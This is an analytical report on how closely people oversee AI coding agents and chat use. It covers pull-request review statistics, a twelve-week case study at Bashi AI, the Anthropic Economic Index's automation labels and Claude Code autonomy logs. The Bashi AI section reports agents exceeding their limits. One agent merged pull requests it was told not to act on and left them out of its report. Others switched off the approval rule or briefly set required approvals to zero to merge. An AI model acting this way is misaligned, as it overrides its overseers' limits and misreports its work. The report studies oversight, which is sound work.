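Duma and colleagues found that 84% of the 33,596 agent pull requests in AIDev's popular repositories received no review from a person. Taken alone, this figure suggests that developers had largely stopped checking what agents wrote.

The researchers also compared how pull requests by people and by agents fared in the repositories that had both. They removed more than 1,000 supposedly human pull requests that turned out to come from bots or AI tools. The table below converts their counts to shares of all pull requests in each group.

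| Pull requests | Number | No recorded review | Reviews only by AI or other automated tools | At least one person took part |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| By agents, all popular repositories | 33,596 | 61.4% | 22.7% | 15.9% |
| By agents, repositories with both kinds of author | 9,616 | 28.9% | 41.0% | 30.1% |
| By people, repositories with both kinds of author | 5,574 | 34.5% | 34.7% | 30.8% |

In the shared repositories, people took part in reviewing 2,896 of the 9,616 agent pull requests and 1,718 of the 5,574 human ones. The two rates differ by less than one percentage point. (Duma and colleagues' text gives a figure of 40.34% for the reviewed agent pull requests on which people and AI both commented, but their counts, 4,034 of 12,975, make it 31%.)

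The 84% therefore comes mostly from the other repositories. Excluding the shared repositories leaves 23,980 agent pull requests, and people took part in reviewing only 2,454 (10%) of them. The comparison includes no human pull requests from these other repositories. Some are probably one-person projects in which the owner writes code directly, uses an agent for larger changes and has no colleague to ask for a review. Such projects may have had no recorded review before they used agents either.

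The earlier version of AIDev shows a similar pattern. In projects with at least 500 stars, Li and colleagues found that 58% of agent pull requests and 75% of human ones had no explicit review. Sparse review was normal in open-source software, at least judging by the reviews GitHub records.

This removes most of the support for the claim that developers were checking agents less than they checked each other, but it doesn't settle whether anybody judged the agents' changes. A developer who writes a pull request has judged the code, even if a colleague merges it unread. If nobody reads an agent's pull request, no person has judged it. Equal rates of review by a second person could therefore hide a difference in how many changes were merged without any human judgment.

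*3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (Agarwal, Miller and colleagues, 2026) reports that the developer who started the agent was the only person to examine 40.1% of agent pull requests. The corresponding figure for human pull requests was 21.5%. Agents' work gets more independent review than people's work if that developer counts as an independent reviewer, but less if the developer counts as an author checking their own code. How the developer is classified matters for software quality, since authors tend to miss their own mistakes. It matters less for delegation, because a developer who reads an agent's change and accepts it has judged it either way.

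Duma and colleagues counted a pull request without review comments as unreviewed, even though somebody might have read the change and approved it silently. They warn against treating their results as proof that oversight has declined. Their method could also overstate oversight, because they counted comments that say only "thanks" or "lgtm" ("looks good to me") as human review.

In the shared repositories, 26% of people's comments on agent pull requests were commands to an AI tool, such as an instruction to fix a failed test, compared with under 2% on human pull requests. Duma and colleagues separate these commands from evaluation, but a person who tells an agent to fix something has often judged the code inadequate. In such cases, the command is reasonable evidence of assistance.

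### Quick merges, AI reviewers and reverted changes

In 282 repositories with pull requests from both agents and humans, Russo found that projects merged 9.6% of agent pull requests within two minutes and without any recorded review or comment, compared with 2.9% of human ones. Two minutes isn't long enough to read a large change, so this is stronger evidence than the 84% that projects accepted code nobody had judged.

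The time to merge still doesn't show conclusively how much review a change received, because it is measured only from when the pull request opens. A Codex user might spend half an hour reading the agent's work, then open a pull request and merge it at once. The person who started the agent was also an owner or member of the project in 44% of cases, compared with 28% for people who wrote pull requests themselves. Owners and members can often merge their own changes.

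Russo estimated that differences between repositories accounted for about two-fifths of the variation in how long agents' pull requests took to be merged or closed, after allowing for the size of the change, the agent and the project's visible features. These times also varied more between repositories for agents' changes than for people's. How closely people checked an agent's work may therefore have depended on the project as well as on what the agent could do.

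Few projects had written rules about contributions from agents. Of the 316 repositories that Russo examined for policies, 169 had a file of instructions for an agent, but only seven had such a rule in force when an agent's contribution arrived. Most projects seem to have decided how much to check by habit or by general rules written for people.

The evidence is mixed on whether people checked agents' code less over time. Agarwal and colleagues followed projects' full histories and found that, in mid-2025, more than half of merged agent pull requests had no human review. By early 2026 the share had fallen close to the level for human pull requests, about 14%. They suggest that developers were at first willing to merge agents' work unchecked but later treated it like anyone else's. But they also cite a study by Yu and colleagues that followed individual reviewers and found that they approved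 more and commented less over time. Both findings could be true if careful projects adopted agents later, while people already using them grew more relaxed about checking.

Duma and colleagues found that 69% of human pull requests had no review by a person, which is also far above the 14% baseline. Agarwal and colleagues looked only at merged changes and used a different set of projects, but a gap this large probably means the two studies count different things as review. The studies' trends and comparisons are more useful than their absolute levels.

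AI tools did a growing share of the reviewing, so one AI may have been accepting another's work. *From Industry Claims to Empirical Reality* (Chowdhury, Banik and colleagues, 2026) compared agent pull requests that had drawn comments but no formal approval or request for changes. Projects merged 45% of those with comments only from automated reviewers (127 of 281) and 68% of those with comments only from people (804 of 1,176). In this sample, no pull request with only automated reviewers had a formal approval, so the tools were giving advice and not accepting the work themselves.

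Chowdhury and colleagues partly blame the lower merge rate on unhelpful comments from the AI reviewers, but their test can't establish this because they rated comments only on pull requests that had failed. The comments on successful ones may have been just as unhelpful. People may also have chosen to comment on changes they already wanted. The busiest automated reviewer on the failed pull requests was GitHub's security scanner, which Li and colleagues describe as rule-based rather than AI.

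If reviewers were accepting bad code from agents, developers should have had to undo more of it after the merge, though this is only a rough check. Kraishan (2026), in *Not All Agents Are Equal*, looked for signs of such reversals in the 90 days after each merge. The reversal rate was 11.5% for people, 6.1% for Codex and 14.5% for Devin, and the other three agents were close to the human rate.

These rates come from an indirect method. Kraishan looked at the file that each pull request had changed most and searched its later commits for messages that mentioned a revert. Such a message may refer to a different change to the same file, and a developer who rewrites bad code without mentioning a revert won't be counted. Codex also had easier work. Li and colleagues classed 21% of its pull requests as documentation, compared with 8% of people's, and a mistake in documentation rarely breaks a program.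 The results are some evidence that agents did not add large amounts of bad code, but they don't show whether people checked the agents' work, since good code can also be accepted without review.

### The approvals at Bashi AI

Studies of public projects can't show what happens inside a developer's account. *Who Approved This?* (Manji, 2026) describes twelve weeks of work, from July 21 to October 16, 2026, at Bashi AI, a small London company whose technical lead compared GitHub's records with saved transcripts of the agents' sessions. The events come a year after the first rush to adopt agents, but they show a weakness in the kind of record the 2025 figures depend on.

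Bashi AI builds software that helps credit funds assess borrowers. The software reads financial documents, extracts the figures and drafts a memo, and human analysts make the credit decision. The company was preparing for a SOC 2 audit, an outside examination of how a firm protects its customers' data, and expected the auditor to ask who had approved each change to the software. It therefore allowed a change into the main version of the code only if the change had passed the tests and an account other than the author's had approved it.

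Three people worked on the code, Manji and two engineers. Manji ran many Claude Code sessions at once. The sessions had no GitHub identities of their own and worked through Manji's account, which could open, approve and merge pull requests and change the rules for merging. Agents had some part in at least 657 of the company's 786 merged pull requests, judging by explicit markers and the account that opened each one.

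The approval rule was continuously in force from October 3, and all 263 merges into the main code satisfied it, not counting routine updates by a bot. An engineer's account approved 192 of them. The other 71, or 27%, were approved only by Manji's account, and the transcripts show that an agent submitted every one of those approvals. In 57 of the 71 cases, the change itself also showed signs of work by another agent, although GitHub's record showed one colleague checking another.

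Manji had intended the process to work this way. One session, acting as a project manager, reviewed an engineer's pull request, confirmed that the latest version had passed its tests, and submitted an approval as Manji. Sometimes Manji had made the decision, and at other times Manji had left it to sessions whose job was to look for faults. Manji didn't record which decisions were delegated, and neither GitHub nor the transcripts show it. It would therefore be wrong to say that AI decided all 71, and nobody can now determine how many it did decide.

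The table below shows how the same entry in GitHub's record can hide different decisions.

| What happened | Account in the record | Who judged the change |
|---|---|---|
| A person reviews the change and a bot merges it | The bot's | The person |
| A bot merges the change because the tests passed | The bot's | Nobody |
| A person decides, and an agent submits the approval | The person's | The person |
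| An agent decides and submits the approval through a person's account | The person's | The agent |

Chung and Hassan had this problem with bots' accounts, and Bashi AI had it with a person's account. If Bashi AI's records had been in their sample, Chung and Hassan would have classed the accepting account as human in all 71 cases.

The engineers' approvals are a little easier to interpret, because Manji asked them how they worked. One said that agents read the changes, ran the tests and drafted the reviews. The engineer then checked the agents' findings, often against real data, and decided whether to approve, usually after reading a good part of the change but not every line. This is still task assistance, because a person with the authority to refuse made the decision, but someone who checks an agent's findings may never notice what the agent missed.

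A human decision could also be recorded but not followed. On October 16 the same engineer approved two changes on condition that somebody first fixed a figure that could wrongly pass as valid. GitHub cannot enforce a condition written in an approval, so it recorded both as ordinary approvals. Both changes were then merged through Manji's account without the fix.

Agents at Bashi AI sometimes exceeded their instructions or bypassed the approval rule. In August, a session told to do research and take no action merged two pull requests and left them out of its report. Before October 3, sessions repeatedly switched off the rule's enforcement, in some cases under an emergency procedure the company had recorded. On September 29, a script set the number of required approvals to zero, merged one change and restored the setting ten seconds later. Manji's account could suspend the rule, so every session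 that used the account could too.

A later episode was probably less serious than it looks in the log. On October 14 an agent merged seven linked pull requests in 58 seconds. For six of them, the tests on the final version didn't start until about 8 to 11 minutes after the merge. But the agent was combining the changes on working branches that the rule did not cover. An engineer approved the combined version, and it passed its tests before it entered the main code. A count of merges would include seven very fast ones by the technical lead, even though people could still stop the combined version from entering the main code.

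The case covers only one company, one repository and three people, and the rule was continuously in force for only two weeks. Manji directed the agents, chose which incidents to describe and wrote the paper with help from Claude. The engineers were answering questions from their own manager. No transcripts were available from their computers, so agents may have submitted some of their approvals too. The 27% is therefore not an estimate for other companies. The case does prove that a complete set of human approvals does not necessarily show that a human made any particular decision.

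It is also unclear how far findings from public repositories apply to private ones. Open-source maintainers often review code from strangers, while employees mostly review colleagues' work under company rules. Companies rarely publish records of these reviews. AIDev's popular subset ends in July 2025 and includes only 459 pull requests from Claude Code. It can't show how a bank or a hospital accepted an agent's changes that year, or whether those changes affected a decision about a customer.

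For better records, Manji proposes that agents have their own accounts, that only people's approvals count, and that only people be able to change the rules. Bashi AI had done none of this three days after the study ended, although it planned to give its agents separate identities before the audit. According to Manji, GitHub has let projects count Copilot's approval toward the number they require since September 2026, which makes it easier to leave people out. Projects that allow this hand over part of the decision, but the approval is at least recorded under Copilot's name.

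## How the Anthropic Economic Index separates automation from augmentation

GitHub's records cover only software, while the Anthropic Economic Index, a series of reports by the company that makes Claude, covers almost everything people ask Claude to do, from fixing code to planning lessons. It divides those uses into automation, where the AI completes a task, and augmentation, where a person works or learns with it. In September 2025, Anthropic reported that automation had overtaken augmentation on its chat website and accounted for 77% of the requests it sampled from customers' software. Both findings are indirect measures of delegation, because they rely on a model's classification of transcripts, which don't show what people did with the answers.

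### From a conversation to a label

Handa, Tamkin and colleagues described the method in the first report, *Which Economic Tasks are Performed with AI?*, published in February 2025. They sampled one million conversations from December 16 to 23, 2024, on the Free and Pro plans of Claude.ai, the chat website. They excluded the plans for teams and large companies and all API traffic, which is requests that a customer's software sends to the model.

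Nobody at Anthropic read the sampled conversations. A system called Clio passed them through Claude and released only totals. *Clio* (2024) compares this to Google Trends, which shows what the public searches for without showing any one person's searches. Claude processed each conversation in three steps:

1. It answered yes or no to whether the conversation possibly involved an occupational task, and the researchers dropped the rest.
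2. It matched the conversation to one of 19,530 tasks in O\*NET, the US Department of Labor's database of what people do in each occupation. That list is too long for a single prompt, so the researchers arranged it as a tree with 12 broad groups at the top and 474 narrower ones below. Claude chose a branch at each level until it reached one task.
3. It chose one of five patterns to describe how the person had worked with the AI.

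For privacy, the totals leave out any task with fewer than 15 conversations or fewer than five accounts. The third step separates automation from augmentation.

| Pattern | Group | What the person does | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Directive | Automation | Hands over a whole task with little back-and-forth | Asks for a document in a different format |
| Feedback loop | Automation | Mainly reports what happened when they tried the result | Pastes in each new error message from a program |
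| Task iteration | Augmentation | Asks for changes to the AI's drafts | Wants more numbers in a marketing plan |
| Learning | Augmentation | Wants an explanation | Asks how neural networks work |
| Validation | Augmentation | Has the AI check their own work | Asks whether a database query is correct |

Claude's instructions for this step were to look at how the person structured requests and engaged with the AI. Claude picked the most frequent pattern if a conversation contained several, and could answer "None" if the pattern was unclear. The instructions didn't cover the stakes or what the person did with the answer.

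Handa and colleagues checked 150 labels by hand and judged that 90.7% were the best of the five. They could read these conversations because users had submitted them as feedback, so the sample may not be typical. The labels are good enough to show broad differences between kinds of use, but the boundary between iteration and feedback loops is unclear. In the first report, a person who calls a draft a good start and asks for more detail is iterating, which is augmentation. In a 2026 edition of the Index, Anthropic uses a very similar case, in which a person asks for an edit to an email and then asks to make it more casual, as an example of a feedback loop, which is automation. Many ordinary conversations about drafts could therefore get either label.

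Some of the conversations also aren't for work. Handa and colleagues found that 23% of those that passed the first step were unrelated to a job, but kept them because a task such as planning a personal diet resembles what a dietitian does. When Anthropic began sorting conversations by purpose in November 2025, it classed 46% as work, 35% as personal and 19% as coursework, so the headline automation figure includes some homework.

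### The figures from 2024 to 2026

| Data from | Automation | Augmentation | Directive use | Model that chose the labels, and other changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| December 2024 | 43% (later 41%) | 57% (later 56%) | 27% | A Claude model; Free and Pro plans |
| February–March 2025 | No change reported | No change reported | – | Claude Sonnet 3.7 |
| August 2025 | 49% | 47% | 39% | Claude Sonnet 4; first sample of API traffic |
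| November 2025 | 45% | 52% | 32% | Claude Sonnet 4.5; Max plan added |
| February 2026 | 44% | 53% | – | Sample coincides with the release of Claude Opus 4.6 |

All percentages in the table are for Claude.ai. The original 43% and 57% add up to 100%, apparently because they leave out conversations that fit no pattern. *Economic primitives* (Anthropic, 2026) restates them as 41% and 56%, which are better for comparison with the later rows.

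The second row comes from *Insights from Claude 3.7 Sonnet* (Anthropic, 2025). Its summary, which the website pixelsham reposted in *Anthropic Economic Index*, reports no change in the balance between automation and augmentation. *The Anthropic Economic Index report* (Appel, McCrory and colleagues, 2025) then found that automation jumped in August, exceeding augmentation for the first time, and described this as users trusting Claude with more autonomy. Three months later augmentation was ahead again.

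*Learning curves* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that augmentation rose slightly further in the February 2026 data. PPC Land, a marketing news site, puts augmentation at 53%, and Business Data Solutions' *Anthropic Economic Index report 5* (2026) puts automation at 44%.

Anthropic changed the method more thoroughly for the next edition, which covers the spring of 2026. It sampled conversations every day instead of over one week, combined chat with Cowork (a product for longer agent tasks), and sorted conversations by what they produced, such as a report or a recipe. A split calculated from these data wouldn't be directly comparable with the rows above.

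### Why the figures moved

The changes are too large to be chance, since the margin of error on a share near 50% is about a tenth of a percentage point in a random sample of a million conversations. The remaining possible explanations are changes in the model that labels the conversations, the people in the sample, the product they used, or what they delegated.

Appel and colleagues tested the first of these. With Sonnet 4, they had measured automation at 49% in August, but when they ran the same data through the older Sonnet 3.7, the figure was 45%. The November figure, from a third model, Sonnet 4.5, was also 45%. *Economic primitives* notes that such effects tend to be modest, but the four-point fall from August to November is no larger than the difference that changing the model made on identical data. Running Sonnet 4 on the November conversations would be a fairer test.

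The rise before August is better supported, though it was probably smaller than it looked. The second report used Sonnet 3.7 and found the same balance as the first. If automation was still near 41% at the time of that report, the Sonnet 3.7 figure for August implies a rise of about four points, half the eight-point rise in the table. Appel and colleagues also found that directive use had increased significantly whichever model was used for labeling, and in a wide range of occupations.

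Directive use fell by seven points between August and November, which is harder to attribute to the choice of model. But automation as a whole fell by only four points, which implies that feedback loops, the other kind of automation, grew from about 10% of conversations to about 13%. Some directive use may have shifted to feedback loops, as would happen if people went back to pasting in error messages a little more often.

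A change in who uses the site can also move the overall automation share. Suppose half of coding conversations count as automation but only 30% of personal ones do. If coding fell from 40% to 30% of all conversations and personal use filled the gap, the automation share would drop by two percentage points without anyone changing their habits. Something like this was happening by February 2026. *Learning curves* reports that coursework fell from 19% to 12% of conversations in three months while personal use rose from 35% to 42%. Some students were on winter break, new and more casual users were signing up, and coding was moving from the website to Claude Code. But this can't be the main explanation for the earlier swings, because both the August rise and the November fall appeared across many kinds of task.

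Anthropic suggests that new features encouraged collaboration in November. It had added file creation, memory that persists between conversations, and Skills, which let users customize how Claude does a job. The explanation is plausible for file creation, since a person who receives a draft presentation will often ask for changes. It's less obvious for memory, which saves people from re-explaining their situation and could make one-line requests more common.

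In later data from Anthropic, the typical chat or Cowork conversation that produced a blog post or article took 13 rounds of back-and-forth, while the typical Claude Code session that produced one had a single human prompt. Claude also had more autonomy in Claude Code when both products ran the same model. A company could therefore raise its automation share by moving employees to a different tool, even if they still checked every article before publishing it.

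### Experienced users and low-adoption countries

Appel and colleagues offered two explanations for the August rise: the models had improved, or users had learned to trust them with whole tasks. If the second explanation were right, experienced users should be more directive. But *Learning curves* found that people who had signed up at least six months earlier iterated more and gave fewer directive instructions than newer users, and Claude rated their conversations as successful more often. Anthropic says this counts against its earlier hypothesis. It also warns that people who tried Claude and gave up are missing from the experienced group, so the comparison doesn't show what any one person learned.

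The differences between countries are just as hard to reconcile with the idea that automation grows with familiarity. Appel and colleagues measured adoption by dividing a country's share of Claude use by its share of the working-age population. Israel scored 7 and India 0.27. Countries with low scores had higher automation shares, but they also used Claude more for coding, so the researchers adjusted for the mix of tasks.

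The adjustment starts with the automation share a country would have if it automated each task at the worldwide rate. For example, a country's use might be 60% coding, which is 50% automated worldwide, and 40% tutoring, which is 30% automated. Its expected share would be 0.6 × 50% + 0.4 × 30%, or 42%. If its actual share were 50%, its task mix would not explain the extra eight percentage points. The researchers similarly removed the part of each country's adoption score that its task mix predicted, then compared the remaining differences in adoption and automation. Each extra point of adoption was associated with an automation share about three percentage points lower.

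Appel and colleagues suggest cultural and economic causes, or a tendency for each country's early adopters to automate more. The finding about experienced users doesn't fit the second explanation well, although early adopters in India may have little in common with those in Israel. The adjustment may also be incomplete because O\*NET's tasks are broad. *Economic primitives* notes that "debugging" could mean fixing a small error or reworking an entire program, so users in two countries with the same mix of tasks may be asking for quite different things.

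Neither finding is about decisions. People in a low-adoption country may have given more one-line instructions because they were translating documents, and having a document translated in one step doesn't give up control of anything important. Automated traffic can also raise the share of directive use. Utah's directive score in August 2025 was far above average, and a notable fraction of the state's usage appeared to come from coordinated abuse. Appel and colleagues checked that this didn't drive their results, but directive use doesn't always come from a person who trusts the AI.

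In 2026 Anthropic linked survey answers from about 9,700 people to a sample of their sessions. People with more automated sessions said that AI could do a larger share of their work unaided, and they were more optimistic about their pay and job prospects. Anthropic can't rule out that people who are enthusiastic about AI are more willing to hand over whole tasks.

### Why API traffic looks automated

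The August 2025 API sample contained one million records from customers who accounted for roughly half of Anthropic's direct API use. Appel and colleagues classed 77% of the records as automation and 12% as augmentation, leaving 11% in neither group. Automation was more common than augmentation in 97% of O\*NET tasks, compared with 47% on Claude.ai.

An API request is usually an instruction written in advance. For example, a shop's software might send Claude each customer email with the same instruction to sort it as a complaint, a question or an order. This task doesn't require Claude to explain its answer or revise a draft, so the exchange looks directive. It would look the same if the software sorted patients' messages for a hospital.

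Iteration is hard to see in the API data because each record is a single request and its response, with no link to earlier exchanges. Suppose a lawyer uses a drafting program built on Claude to rewrite a clause six times before accepting the wording. On Claude.ai, that would be one conversation, probably labeled as task iteration. In the API data, it could be six records, each containing a clear instruction and a finished result. All six could count as automation, even though the lawyer judged every version.

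The 97% is a share of tasks, not requests. A task that is slightly more automated than augmented counts the same as one that is automated every time, and a rare task counts as much as a common one. When privacy rules hid the number for a pattern, the researchers also entered it as zero. If a task had 16 directive records, 14 of task iteration and 10 of learning, and the rule hid any number below 15, the task would count as dominated by automation even though augmentation accounted for 24 of the 40 records. These zeros make the 97% less precise than it looks, but they can't explain the whole gap between 97% and 47%, since the researchers treated hidden numbers from Claude.ai the same way.

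In November 2025 about three-quarters of API records were still automation, and 64% were directive, twice the share on Claude.ai. *Economic primitives* introduced a separate rating of AI autonomy, from 1 to 5, for how much decision-making a user leaves to Claude. It found that people on Claude.ai gave the model more autonomy on average than API customers did. The higher directive share on the API therefore doesn't seem to mean that Claude was making more of the choices there. Much API work was probably narrow and closely specified, which makes it easy to automate and leaves Claude little to decide.

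The API figures became even harder to interpret in February 2026. *Learning curves* reports that automation fell sharply in API traffic while augmentation rose only slightly, so the share that fit neither group must have grown. Claude Code is a likely cause, because it was sending much more of the traffic and splits a coding job into many small requests. A single request, such as a search through one file, may not resemble any of the five patterns. Agents were spreading at the time, so the fall probably reflects how the Index divides work into records more than companies taking work back from AI.

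The Anthropic Economic Index would probably count an API request as automation whether or not a person checked the answer later. A high automation share is therefore weak evidence that a company has delegated decisions, as is a high share of AI-written code.

### A table of phone numbers and a list of applicants

An office clerk pastes in a messy list of staff phone numbers and asks for a table sorted by surname. Claude returns the table, and the clerk prints it. The conversation is directive because the clerk gave a complete task in one message.

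A recruiter pastes in a job advertisement and 40 applications, and asks Claude to rank the applications from strongest to weakest. Claude returns the ranking. This is also directive, because the recruiter handed over a complete task in one message. But the ranking can affect who gets the job, and how much it matters depends on what the recruiter does next, which the transcript doesn't show.

| What happens | Likely label | Who decides about the applicants? |
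|---|---|---|
| The clerk asks for a sorted phone list and prints it | Directive | There are none |
| The recruiter asks for a ranking, then reads all 40 applications and chooses whom to interview | Directive | The recruiter |
| The company's software asks for the same ranking and rejects everyone below tenth place | Directive | The AI, for the 30 people it ranks lowest |
| The recruiter spends 20 messages refining a ranking with the AI, then lets software reject everyone below tenth place without reading their applications | Task iteration | The AI, for most of the 30, though the recruiter shaped the criteria |

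Only the third and fourth cases delegate a consequential decision, and the fourth counts as augmentation. The automation label can therefore be wrong in both directions as a sign of such delegation. It would exclude the recruiter who collaborates on the method and then stops looking at the candidates, and it would include many phone lists, which involve no consequential decision.

Handa and colleagues acknowledged from the start that they couldn't see whether people copied an answer, checked it against other sources or used it only for inspiration, so they thought the true share of augmentation might be higher. They could also have missed some delegation, because a conversation doesn't show whether its output went straight into a system that acts on it.

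Some API customers used Claude in areas where decisions matter, including recruitment and trading. In August 2025, 1.9% of sampled traffic, or about 19,000 of the million records, went to processing and evaluating business and recruitment data. The category mixes company data with information about candidates and doesn't show how many requests involved ranking them. The share of automated trading and market work at least doubled in the three months to February 2026. PPC Land says humans are largely absent from individual interactions in this category. But Anthropic's description of the work includes proposing investments and informing traders about market conditions, and a trader could still reject a proposal.

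The autonomy rating comes closer to measuring who made the choices. *Economic primitives* gives the example of translating a paragraph into French, which is highly automated but requires little decision-making. In the 2026 edition with the new sampling method, calculations and translations had some of the lowest ratings, while websites, games and presentations had some of the highest. But the rating doesn't measure how much a decision matters. Approving or refusing a loan under strict rules would presumably get a low rating, because the rules leave little to decide, and a children's game would get a high one. A useful measure would need to rate the stakes separately, as Anthropic has since tried to do for individual agent actions, and record whether a person reviewed the result.

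### Asking and doing in ChatGPT

*How People Use ChatGPT*, a 2025 OpenAI study by Chatterji, Cunningham, Deming and colleagues, divides AI use in a way that relates more closely to decisions. The study used an automated classifier to sort a random selection of messages sent on ChatGPT's consumer plans between May 2024 and June 2025 into asking, doing and expressing. National Review quotes the study's definition of asking as seeking information or clarification "to inform a decision", and of doing as wanting the AI to produce something. Expressing covers conversation and feelings.

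According to the summary of results in eDiscovery Today's *Briefing Document Overview How People Use ChatGPT* (2025), asking made up 49% of messages, doing 40% and expressing 11%. Asking grew faster than doing and reached 52% by the middle of 2025. At work, however, 56% of messages were doing, especially writing.

These percentages can't substitute for the Index's. If a person asks for a letter and then asks for a shorter version, both messages count as "doing", but the Index would probably classify the conversation as task iteration, which is augmentation. The percentages also count messages, while the Index counts conversations. Suppose five people each send one directive message and five others each send nine messages while revising a draft. Half of the conversations are directive, but only 5 of the 50 messages are. ChatGPT and Claude.ai users also wanted different things. National Review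 reports that only 4.2% of ChatGPT messages concerned programming, while coding and related tasks were over a third of Claude.ai use in August 2025.

Even so, the trends ran in opposite directions up to the middle of 2025, with asking growing relative to doing in ChatGPT and directive use rising on Claude.ai. The rise on Claude.ai may have been particular to Claude, its users or the way Anthropic classified their conversations, so Anthropic's August figures alone don't show that people everywhere were handing over more of their work.

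HBS AI Institute's *Here's What People Actually Do With ChatGPT* describes help with decisions as one of ChatGPT's main uses at work, whatever a person's job or industry. The Index mostly misses this because a request for advice would usually count as learning, the part of augmentation that seems furthest from delegation. Yet a manager who asks which of two suppliers is more reliable is using AI on a decision that could involve a lot of money, while a directive request for a sorted phone list involves no significant decision.

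Asking for advice is still assistance, because the person makes the choice. But one manager may check ChatGPT's assessment of suppliers against the contracts and a colleague's experience, while another accepts it after a few seconds. Both would count as asking in the OpenAI data, and the messages alone can't show how many people accept the advice with so little checking.

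## How long coding agents worked alone and how closely people watched

A coding agent's session log gives more direct evidence of supervision than a chat transcript because it records when the agent started and stopped, and when a person approved a step, answered a question or interrupted it. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) analyzes such logs from late 2025 and early 2026. Experienced users of Claude Code let it act without asking permission more often than new users did, but they also interrupted it more often. Anthropic concludes that people were changing how they supervised the agent, not necessarily giving up supervision. That is probably true of many users, but the logs don't show how many.

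The researchers used two sources. Their records of Claude Code contain whole sessions, so they could see how long the agent ran and what made it stop, but almost all of that work is programming. To cover other fields, they randomly sampled 998,481 tool calls from the API traffic of thousands of customers. A tool call is a single action an agent takes through a tool, such as editing a file or querying a database. Anthropic couldn't reliably link these calls into sessions, so it had to assess each one separately.

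### Turn length in Claude Code

Anthropic divided each session into turns. A turn starts when Claude begins to work and ends when it finishes, asks a question or is interrupted by the user. The median turn length was about 45 seconds and stayed between 40 and 55 seconds for several months. Only the longest turns grew much. The 99.9th percentile, the length that one turn in a thousand exceeded, rose from under 25 minutes in late September 2025 to over 45 minutes in early January 2026.

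It then fell to about 42 minutes. Anthropic suggests two possible reasons. The number of Claude Code users doubled between January and mid-February, which may have changed the mix of work, and people may have returned from holiday hobby projects to narrower tasks at their jobs.

A developer who sends Claude Code 50 messages a day sends a thousand in 20 working days. If that developer's use were typical, about one turn a month would run for more than 45 minutes, and half would finish within 45 seconds. The near-doubling therefore applies to a very small part of what people did with the agent.

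Turn length is also a poor measure of how much an agent decided. A faster model, or an agent that splits a job among several helper agents, finishes the same work sooner even if people are no more involved. Waiting makes turns longer. Jellyfish Research's *AI Agent Autonomy*, from a company that sells software for tracking engineering teams, examined Claude Code records from spring 2026. The median session lasted one minute, and one in a thousand lasted 94 minutes or more. Among a few of the longest runs, one agent had run for over three hours because it was waiting for an automated build and test process, and another was repeating a check every ten minutes and producing nothing.

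Jellyfish Research classed a turn as having low supervision if the person was active for no more than 30% of the time. By this measure, 83% of the longest turns had low supervision, compared with 9% of the shortest 90%. Long turns fall into this category almost automatically. If a developer types for one minute and the agent works for one minute, the developer's share is 50%. If the agent works for 90 minutes, the share drops to about 1%, even if the developer reads every line as it appears.

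Long turns with low supervision added an average of about 11,800 lines of code after deletions, compared with about 1,000 for long turns with high supervision. At ten lines a minute, reading 11,800 lines would take almost 20 hours. Some of them may have been copied files or generated data, but developers probably didn't read most of the rest. They either checked the unread code another way, such as by running tests, or didn't check it.

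### Automatic approval and interruptions

Claude Code asks the user to approve each action unless full auto-approve is on. Users with fewer than 50 sessions used full auto-approve in about 20% of their sessions, and by 750 sessions the share was over 40%. Over a similar range of experience, users also interrupted Claude more often, from 5% of turns at around ten sessions to about 9%.

Both rates can rise together because a watchful user objects differently under each setting. Suppose the agent is about to delete a folder the user needs. With manual approval, the agent waits, and the user refuses. With auto-approve, the agent goes ahead unless the user notices and interrupts, so an equally attentive user has to interrupt only under auto-approve. On Sheridan and Verplank's scale, switching to auto-approve moves the agent from level five, where it needs approval, to level six, where a person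 can still stop it in time, or to level seven if nobody is watching.

The increase in interruptions by experienced users is evidence against a general lapse in oversight, because interruptions should have become rarer if these users had simply stopped paying attention. It is weaker evidence about the sessions that matter most, those on auto-approve, because the published trends combine all sessions.

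In a hypothetical set of 100 sessions by experienced users, all with the same number of turns, 40 run on auto-approve and 60 on manual approval. Users interrupt 3% of turns in the auto-approved sessions and 13% in the manually approved ones. The overall rate is 0.4 × 3% + 0.6 × 13%, or 9%, which matches Anthropic's figure. But in this example, the users who gave the agent the most freedom interrupted it less than beginners did. Comparing interruption rates within auto-approved sessions would show whether something similar happened in practice.

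Claude sorted a sample of 500,000 interruptions by reason. In 32%, users supplied missing technical context or a correction. In another 17% the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much, and in 7% the user already had enough help to continue alone. If experienced users interrupted for the same reasons as everyone else, they stepped in with context or a correction in only about 3% of turns. Some of the other interruptions also required attention, but a user can stop a stalled agent without having monitored it.

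Experience may not have caused the change in approvals and interruptions. The data cover people who signed up after September 19, 2025, and Anthropic published its results on February 18, 2026, so anyone who reached 750 sessions averaged about five a day. These heavy users may have preferred auto-approve from the start, while people who disliked working this way may have used the product less and never reached 750. Anthropic also mentions that experienced users may attempt harder tasks, which would need more human input.

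Among Anthropic's staff, the average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3 between August and December 2025, while the success rate on their hardest tasks doubled. Anthropic reasonably presents this as progress, because a better agent needs less correction. But neither interventions nor interruptions measure attention by themselves, since fewer interventions can result from better work and more interruptions can result from better monitoring. A stronger test would be to plant known mistakes among an agent's actions and count how many of them users stopped before they caused damage.

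Claude also stopped to ask questions. On the most complex tasks, it did so more than twice as often as on the simplest, and more often than people interrupted it. In 35% of the stops that Anthropic sampled, Claude was offering the user a choice between approaches. But an agent can't ask about a choice it doesn't notice. For example, it might treat a blank income box on a rental application as zero without recognizing that the blank could mean something else.

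If people stopped watching an agent during a session, they would still have a separate check when they reviewed the finished change. The lapse matters more when an action takes effect immediately, such as a message to a customer or a change to a live database.

### Nearly a million separate actions

Claude classified 73% of the API tool calls as involving a person in some way, and 80% as having at least one safeguard, such as restricted permissions or a requirement for human approval. Only 0.8% of the actions appeared to be irreversible. Software engineering accounted for nearly half of the calls, and no other field accounted for more than a few percent.

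About 8,000 of the 998,481 tool calls in the sample, or 0.8%, were irreversible. Many of these may have been trivial, since Anthropic's example of an irreversible action is emailing a customer. Refusing someone credit could do more harm, even though it may be technically reversible. The published totals don't show how many of the 8,000 had a person involved. About 270,000 calls in the sample had no apparent human involvement, and these could include all of the irreversible actions or none.

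Because Anthropic sampled individual calls, jobs that need many actions count for more. The example below describes an invented company that uses agents for two kinds of work.

| Work | Jobs | Tool calls per job | Total tool calls | Does a person take part? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixing software | 10 | 200 | 2,000 | Yes |
| Deciding insurance claims | 100 | 4 | 400 | No |

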